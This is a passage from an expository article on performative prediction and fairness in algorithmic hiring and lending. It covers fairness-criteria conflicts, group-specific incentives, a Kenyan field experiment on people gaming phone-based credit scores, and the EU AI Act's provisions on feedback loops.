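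Hu and Chen also prove that the new equilibrium makes some people better off and nobody worse off than hiring without the quota, provided demand for skilled workers is high enough to keep wages at their maximum. The quota excludes some members of the advantaged group from the temporary market, but they argue that these workers would not have obtained permanent jobs anyway. This leaves out whatever the temporary job was worth to those workers. The theorem also compares only long-run outcomes, and Hu and Chen acknowledge that hiring before the market reaches equilibrium may not satisfy any standard of fairness.

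### Why fairness criteria conflict

Once the groups are equally qualified, a firm can satisfy several fairness criteria that otherwise conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, demonstrated the conflict for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, state a general version for three criteria. Two are demographic parity and predictive parity. The third is error-rate balance, which extends equal opportunity by also requiring equal acceptance rates among unqualified people. According to the theorem, no decision rule can satisfy any two of the three unless it makes no errors or the groups have the same qualification rate. (The statement omits one exception. Hiring by lottery satisfies demographic parity and error-rate balance, since it ignores qualifications altogether.)

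The conflict between error-rate balance and predictive parity follows from a short calculation. If a qualified worker has a chance T of being accepted in either group, and an unqualified worker a chance F, then the share of accepted workers who are qualified is

qT / (qT + (1 − q)F).

This share increases with q, the group's qualification rate, as long as F is above zero. So in the first section's lending example, predictive parity failed when one group's repayment rate fell, even though the lender's error rates stayed the same.

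When a population does not respond to the model, an employer has to accept the difference in qualification rates between groups. Somerstep and colleagues point out that a hiring policy can change these rates, and they aim for a policy that achieves both equality of responses and equality of treatment. Equality of responses means that the groups have equal qualification rates after workers have responded to the policy. Equality of treatment means that all three fairness criteria hold at that point. A policy achieves both exactly when each combination of "qualified or not" and "hired or not" has the same frequency in every group.

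### Why one hiring threshold is not enough

A firm that can set only one threshold for each group may be unable to equalise training rates and balance error rates at the same time. In the pass-or-fail example, suppose group D's training costs run from 0 to 1.25, while group A's still run from 0 to 1. If employers hire everyone who passes, half of A trains but only 40 per cent of D does. For half of D to train as well, training would have to raise D workers' chances of being hired by more than it raises A workers', which would break error-rate balance.

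Somerstep and colleagues prove that in Coate and Loury's model, if training costs are systematically higher in one group, the only policies with equal treatment are those under which nobody in either group trains. They also prove that in a market where skill varies continuously, error-rate balance requires the same threshold for both groups, but a shared threshold cannot equalise qualifications if one group starts with lower skills or faces higher costs.

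The conflict can disappear if workers have many skills and the firm chooses a weight for each one. The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each skill is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.
- Workers can improve some skills, each through a separate action, but not others. The cost of improvement rises with the square of the effort.
- The groups differ either in average starting skills or in the cost of improvement, but not both.

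With enough skills of both kinds, a large set of policies then satisfies both equality of responses and equality of treatment by weighting skills differently for each group. In an invented example that meets the conditions in the proof, group A starts one unit ahead of group D in software skills, the groups are otherwise the same, and workers raise a trainable skill by one unit if the firm gives it a weight of one.

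| Skill | Trainable? | Makes workers productive? | Weight for group A | Weight for group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Interview polish | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Memory | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Handwriting | No | No | 0 | 1 |

Workers in group D learn software and catch up with workers in group A, who practise for interviews instead. The groups now have the same average productivity, the same distribution of hiring scores and the same relation between scores and productivity, so all three fairness criteria hold. Yet the firm judges workers with identical skills by completely different standards depending on their group, and it encourages group A to practise for interviews, which does not make them more productive. When there are more skills, less extreme policies can also meet the criteria. But if group A starts ahead, the firm must still give trainable productive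 skills more total weight for D than for A, and fixed productive skills more for A than for D.

### An algorithm for finding such a policy

To find a policy from data, Somerstep and colleagues use a sample of workers who have not yet responded to the policy and a model of how they will respond. For any policy, the firm uses these to predict the share of each group that will be qualified, the share it will hire, and the share that will be both qualified and hired. If all three shares match across groups, the policy meets both goals.

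The algorithm attaches a penalty to each mismatch, then repeats two steps. It finds the policy with the lowest expected loss after workers respond, including the penalties, and then raises the penalties on the mismatches that remain. It stops when neither step can improve the result by more than a small amount. With random samples, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller group's sample size. The proof allows the firm to choose at random among several policies, but the experiments use a single policy.

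Somerstep and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated labour market where the groups differed in both starting skills and costs, a case the theorem does not cover. They compared it with policies that satisfied one fairness criterion before workers responded. On workers whose data was not used to train it, the algorithm nearly satisfied both error-rate balance and predictive parity, and it brought the groups' qualification rates together. The remaining gaps almost disappeared in the training data, which suggests that they came from sampling error.

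The simulated firm knows exactly how workers respond, and the algorithm also relies on being able to find the best policy for any set of penalties. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that needing to know how workers respond limits where the method applies. The experiment therefore shows only that the criteria can be compatible in a market that behaves as assumed.

### Different rewards for the same decision

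Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, published in April, accept that equal qualification rates remove the conflict, but ask what a decision-maker has to do to equalise them. They focus on the stakes, meaning how much more a person gets from a favourable decision than from an unfavourable one. In hiring, the stakes could be the wage. A person in group g behaves as the decision-maker wants if her cost is at most

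r_g(T − F),

where r_g is the stakes for her group. This is Coate and Loury's training condition with a separate job value for each group.

The method first equalises T and F across the groups, adding randomness to the decisions if necessary, and then adjusts the stakes until the groups behave alike, so that error-rate balance and predictive parity both hold. In the example where group D's training costs run up to 1.25, half of each group trains if the job is worth 1.25 to D and 1 to A, and all three criteria hold. But this means workers in D get 25 per cent more than workers in A for the same job.

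Equalizing error rates can itself weaken the incentive to train. Suppose the test is less accurate for D, so that 70 per cent of its qualified workers and 40 per cent of its unqualified workers pass. To match these rates in A, the employer must hire 82 per cent of the people who pass and 22 per cent of those who fail. The gain from training falls to 0.3 for both groups. With the original job value and group A's training costs, only 30 per cent of A would train, and 43 per cent of its hires would be qualified, below the 60 per cent at which employers are willing to hire. Penn and Patty describe their method as a proof that the criteria can be reconciled and do not recommend it for any particular use.

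They prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable if one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution. Otherwise, there is a cost level below which both groups have the same share of people, and equal stakes can bring both groups to that level. In three of their examples, costs are normally distributed, and people with negative costs behave as desired without any incentive.

| Average cost (standard deviation), group X | Average cost (standard deviation), group Y | Stakes | Share behaving as desired without incentives, X and Y | Share afterwards, both groups |
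|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) | 1 (1) | None for X, positive for Y | 50% and 16% | 50% |
| 0 (2) | 1 (1) | Equal and positive | 50% and 16% | 84% |
| 0 (2) | −1 (1) | Equal and negative | 50% and 84% | 16% |

In the last example, equal stakes can equalise the groups only by punishing good behaviour. Penn and Patty therefore add a requirement that decisions never discourage good behaviour. All their criteria, including equal stakes, can be met at once only if the groups have equal shares of people with costs below some value of zero or more, as in the middle row. This result still holds after small changes to the cost distributions, so it does not depend on a coincidence.

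Penn and Patty argue that their analysis exposes the differential treatment that reforms like Somerstep and colleagues' implicitly rely on. The example with four skills supports this. Somerstep and colleagues' policy pays every hired worker the same wage, but the groups earn it in different ways. Penn and Patty are less convincing when they contrast their fixed inequalities with a population that changes until group differences disappear, because Somerstep and colleagues also hold workers' starting skills and costs fixed. Each new generation therefore arrives with the old gap, and the group-specific policy has to continue. In Hu and Chen's model, the costs instead converge and the quota can end.

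### Are group-specific incentives acceptable?

Quotas and bonuses for one group are easiest to justify when only employers' beliefs hold that group back. Even if two groups have the same abilities and costs, one can be stuck with fewer qualified workers because of how employers treated it in the past. A quota that moves the group to the better equilibrium can be temporary, and so can a bonus if employers already hire some of the group's members. Both workers and employers gain in the end. Requiring identical incentives for both groups from the start may preserve a difference caused only by past treatment.

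If one group's costs are permanently higher, the argument has to rest on fairness. Supporters can say that an equal wage does not give people equal opportunity if some find training harder through no fault of their own. Penn and Patty point out that governments already set fines by income and limit some benefits to people with low incomes. Somerstep and colleagues' approach has another advantage for the disadvantaged group. Because predictive parity holds, hires from that group are as likely to be qualified as anyone else, so employers have no statistical reason to look down on them, as they would under a patronising quota.

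Opponents can reply that group membership is a crude measure of hardship. In the example where the job is worth 1.25 to group D, 80 per cent of D's members have costs within A's range. A worker in A with the same costs, test result and job as a worker in D gets less only because of her group. A fine based on income at least depends on the person's own income.

Most of the extra pay also goes to people whose behaviour it does not change. Employers hire 55 per cent of group D and pay each of them an extra 0.25, or 0.1375 per member of the group. This raises the share who train from 40 to 50 per cent. A grant of 0.125 to each member of D who trains would achieve the same increase at a cost of 0.0625 per member of the group, less than half as much, and the job would pay everyone equally. The grant works only if someone can verify who has trained, which Coate and Loury assume is impossible. Their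 assumption is reasonable for effort at school or good work habits, but less so for a degree or a professional certificate.

The law also treats these methods differently. Coate and Loury describe unequal wages for the same work as a flagrant violation of US equal-employment laws, and Somerstep and colleagues expect labour laws to limit openly discriminatory hiring. But US law can require an employer to justify a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group, a principle Penn and Patty trace to the 1971 case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) presents this doctrine as a legal means of addressing statistical discrimination. Equal stakes can produce the kind of disparity the doctrine covers, so an employer may face legal objections whether it treats the groups alike or differently.

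Much therefore depends on whether a gap comes from beliefs or from costs, and hiring records may not reveal which. A temporary quota can help tell them apart, because a gap that stays closed after the quota ends was probably due to beliefs. A gap that returns is weaker evidence of a difference in costs. In Coate and Loury's example with unclear test results, the gap returns when the quota ends even though the groups have identical costs, while the temporary bonus for workers closes it permanently.

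## What has been measured outside simulation

Economists have measured some of the responses that the simulations assume, using real borrowers, phone users and job seekers. None of these economists followed a lender or employer through a full cycle of retraining.

### Paying people to use their phones like high earners

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment in Nairobi to measure how people game such scores. At the time, an estimated 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan.

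The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and gave them an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made. Because financial regulations prevented them from making loans, the researchers instead paid participants each week according to a rule. The average payment was about the size of a typical digital loan.

In control weeks, phone use did not affect the payment. In other weeks, the payment depended on one behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having a high income or another characteristic, such as high intelligence. Some saw only the target, while others also saw the formula and a calculator to work out their earnings.

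The true values came from a survey at enrolment or from phone use in the first week, so participants' later behaviour could not change them. The experiment therefore measures only gaming, not real improvement in participants.

### What it costs to change a behaviour

The researchers assume that a participant with natural behaviour x, facing a rule that pays α + β·x, weighs the extra payment against a cost that grows with the square of the change. She then moves to

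x + C⁻¹β,

where the matrix C describes her costs. This is the assumed response −εθ of the simulated credit scorer, with the sign reversed because participants want a high score, and with costs that differ between behaviours and people. The random prices made it possible to estimate those costs.

If changing one behaviour does not affect the cost of changing another, each behaviour changes by its price divided by the cost of changing it. The table shows the results for a participant with a typical ability to change her behaviour.

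| Behaviour | Estimated cost, in cents per action squared | Extra actions a week at a price of one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside her contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

These estimates are uncertain. In a direct comparison, each extra cent per text led people to send 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16. None of the paper's five such comparisons is statistically significant by itself, although a joint test clearly rejects the hypothesis that nobody responded. Paying for missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. The researchers left such side effects out of their cost estimates because they could not measure most of them precisely.

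People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Adding a constant to the score, which could cancel the uniform shift in the simulated credit scorer, could not cancel these differences. Björkegren and colleagues found that much of the benefit of anticipating people's responses came from allowing for these differences. When they left the differences out of their model, it predicted the errors of published rules no better than if they had assumed that nobody responded.

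### An ordinary rule and one that anticipates gaming

The ordinary rule was a LASSO regression, a linear model with a penalty that drops weak features. It predicts each person's characteristic from her natural behaviour. The robust rule minimises the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²,

where y is the payment that the person's true characteristic warrants. Because β affects both the prediction and the behaviour, this is performative risk under squared error. The robust rule is therefore the performative optimum among rules of this form if the estimated costs are correct. The approach resembles the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues. Both rules also carried a LASSO penalty that limited them to three features, so that participants could understand them.

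For income, the rules paid these amounts, in cents per action:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule puts much less weight on texts sent, which are the easiest behaviour to change. Given the estimated difficulty of changing each behaviour, a typical participant facing the ordinary rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make one more call, which would raise her payment by about 5 cents. The average payment was over $3, so typical gaming would do little damage, and the main problem is probably people who respond far more than average.

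Participants who saw the ordinary income formula sent 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls, both in the rewarded direction, but neither change is statistically significant. Those who did not see it tended to do the opposite. Across all the targets, 75 per cent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 38.5 per cent when they had to guess what it rewarded.

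The next table gives the root mean squared error, in dollars, for all targets together. The error is the gap between what the rule paid and what the person's true characteristic warranted.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody responds | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Measured, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Expected, formula public | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Measured, formula public | 4.64 | 4.13 |

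Publishing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23 per cent. The published robust formula had an error only 9 per cent above that of the ordinary formula when secret. With both formulas public, the robust formula's error was 11 per cent lower than the ordinary one's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5 per cent and could easily be chance (p = 0.495). An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported somewhat different figures, based on only three targets.

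The cost model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated the ordinary rule's error. It predicted that publication would raise the ordinary rule's error by about $4.10 above the level with no response, but the measured rise was about $1. A lender relying on such a model would overestimate the danger of publishing its existing rule.

The experiment may also overstate how much a robust rule usually helps. Björkegren and colleagues favoured targets for which the two rules differed substantially, and they acknowledge that these targets may be unusually sensitive to gaming. However, the robust rules they deployed were not the best available, because the rules used preliminary cost estimates and, in some weeks, contained a calculation error. The researchers estimate that the median rule still achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement.

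Anticipating how people will respond to a rule also cannot make the data behind it more predictive. Phone use explained under 3 per cent of the variation in participants' incomes, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as the ordinary income rule, even if nobody had gamed it.

### What retraining would have done

Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining rather than retraining a rule on participants' altered behaviour. Their first simulation used an invented population in which half the people found gaming the rule ten times as hard as the other half did. The retrained rule alternated between two sets of weights. Its squared error was always below 2 on the data used to fit it, but once people responded, the error alternated between about 4,200 and 1,490 in the early rounds, and between about 8,400 and 1,100 after a thousand rounds. The robust rule had an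 error of about 7.

They then simulated retraining with the costs estimated in Kenya. After about four rounds, the retrained rule performed almost as well as the robust one, but then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually performed worse than if it had never been retrained. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing repeated risk minimisation with real people's responses. But the cost model overestimated how badly gaming would damage the ordinary rules, so it may also overestimate this decline.

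A lender might not want to pay applicants for months to learn how they respond to incentives. The researchers tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond. In simulation, a rule based on these predictions achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence.

### Interest rates and default

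Phone users in the Kenyan experiment could change their features but not their true characteristics. Loan terms can change whether borrowers default, but defaults may also rise after a rate increase because safer borrowers have left. Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated these explanations in *Observing Unobservables*, using a randomised experiment at a large South African lender.

In 2003, the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a random interest rate. After a client accepted, the lender revealed the rate she would actually pay, which was also random. Among clients who paid the same low rate, some had agreed to a high rate and others to a low one. Any difference in default between these groups must come from who accepted each offer, since both faced the same terms. Clients who accepted the same offer could also end up paying different rates, and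 a difference in default between them comes from the terms rather than from who chose to borrow.

The lender also promised some randomly chosen borrowers lower rates on future loans if they repaid. This incentive could change their behaviour without changing what they owed on the current loan.

Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that contract terms affect repayment through moral hazard, meaning that borrowers make less effort to repay when they have less to gain from it. They roughly estimate that moral hazard accounts for 13 to 21 per cent of defaults, or about 2 to 3 percentage points if 15 per cent of borrowers default. This supports the central assumption of the bank example in the first section.

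However, the figure reflects contract terms in general, including the promise of cheaper future loans, rather than the effect of a score, so it does not measure the ε in the coin example. The lender also set the rates at random, whereas a lender using a scoring model would charge more to people with higher predicted risk. If those people are more sensitive to high rates, the feedback from a real model could be stronger than the experiment suggests.

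Karlan and Zinman found weaker evidence that the advertised rate changed the hidden riskiness of the people who borrowed. Of these measurements, this one comes closest to measuring how a lender changes its own applicant pool, and it gives limited support to simulations in which safer borrowers leave as rates rise. The letters went only to former clients who had repaid well, so a lender advertising to strangers might see a larger change in who applies.

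### Borrowers who see their credit scores

In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman studied how borrowers respond to information about their own credit scores. They ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received messages saying they could view their score. Borrowers who were sent the messages made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. A survey suggested that the messages also made people less likely to overestimate their scores.

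Paying on time is a real improvement, unlike sending fewer texts to look rich. It also changes both the outcomes and the features in a lender's data, since a missed payment is an outcome today and a feature in the next application. The experiment measured how people respond to learning their scores under a fixed formula, not how they would respond if the lender changed the weights, which is what the distribution map describes.

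### Predictions that decide who gets job training

Employment services in several countries predict who will stay unemployed for a long time, then use the predictions to decide whom to help. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, argue that a fairness check on the predictions misses the effects of that help. They propose comparing an inequality before deployment, such as the gap in re-employment between women and men, with its likely size afterwards, and call this prospective fairness.

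The same prediction can have opposite effects under different policies. The employment service in Flanders uses risk scores to contact the people at highest risk first. Austria's proposed system would instead concentrate support on people with middling prospects and offer little to those with the worst. Its "obligation to care" feature, which applies only to women, lowers their predicted chance of finding work. A woman with a high risk score might therefore lose support in Austria, though she would get it sooner in Flanders.

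An invented example illustrates the difference. Equal numbers of women and men are looking for work, and 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men are at high risk of long-term unemployment. Without training, 50 per cent of the high-risk people and 20 per cent of the others become long-term unemployed. With training, 40 and 15 per cent do. There are training places for half of the job seekers.

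| Who gets the places | Long-term unemployed women | Long-term unemployed men | Gap, in points | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of everyone | 34% | 28.5% | 5.5 | 31.25% |
| Everyone at high risk | 32% | 28% | 4 | 30% |
| Everyone not at high risk | 36% | 29% | 7 | 32.5% |
| Half of each gender, high risk first | 33% | 27.5% | 5.5 | 30.25% |

The last row shows the result of applying demographic parity to the training places. This rule leaves some high-risk women without training and gives places to lower-risk men, so the gap is wider than when everyone at high risk gets a place.

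Making such a forecast from existing records requires knowing how much each programme helps different kinds of people and how the new policy would assign them. Zezulka and Genin cite evidence that such programmes have small positive effects on average, but that the effects vary widely. They also cite research suggesting that caseworkers in Switzerland assigned people to programmes effectively at random. If so, comparing people who did and did not take part gives a fair estimate of the effect.

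In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024), Zezulka and Genin applied this approach to records from the Swiss public employment service. Requiring risk predictions to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity made the simulated policies less effective at reducing long-term unemployment and at closing the gender gap. The job seekers and their outcomes were real, but no employment service had put these policies into practice. The forecasts could be wrong if, for example, a programme works less well once many more people join it.

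Suppose a job centre in Bavaria uses a model to choose people for job training, the training helps them find work, and the centre then retrains the model on the changed outcomes. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask whether the employment service can trust that model in the rest of Germany, where people will respond to it too.

The paper proves limits on how much worse the model could perform outside the trial. In the worst case, people in the trial respond in ways that make the predictions look right, while the wider population responds in ways that make them wrong. The limits depend on the sample's size and on the share of people in it whose outcomes the predictions changed, which would be 20 per cent for 200 out of 1,000 job seekers. Assigning more people to training therefore helps more of them but weakens the guarantee about the model's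 accuracy elsewhere.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits on error with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, which contain more than 60 million rows. Although the records are real, the result is a worst-case guarantee, so actual errors could be much smaller. It does not measure how far a deployed model changed the German labour market.

### Why nobody has measured the full cycle

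Even detecting that a model has changed its own data is difficult. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected such a change. They proposed a test that temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. For example, a lender might label alternate income bands as good and bad risks, then swap the labels after a fixed number of applications. If a band's share of applicants rose whenever it was labeled a good risk, the labels would probably be affecting who applied.

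The test worked well on synthetic data and on datasets to which the researchers had added feedback. They set the significance threshold at 1 per cent, but the test raised a false alarm in up to 20 per cent of runs without feedback, depending on the settings. To use it, lenders would also have to approve and refuse people for no good reason. Each main experiment used 100,000 data points per run, and real borrowers would take much longer to respond than simulated ones.

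Evidence from hiring is also incomplete. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people who believe an AI is assessing them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional. But they were reacting to their beliefs about AI in general, not to the weights of a particular résumé screener. In *Hiring as Exploration*, applicants could not respond to the models.

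A full test would have to assign some branches or job offices to a retrained model and others to a fixed one, then follow both groups through several rounds. It would also need outcomes for some of the people each model refused. Among tests of gaming, the Kenyan experiment came closest to this, but it stopped after people had responded to the deployed rules.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after deployment. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The high-risk category includes systems used to assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems used to recruit or select job applicants. The requirement was originally due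 to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The wording most clearly fits a model that updates itself while in use. It is less clear whether it also covers a model that a bank refits and redeploys once a year, which is the kind of retraining most of the theory describes.
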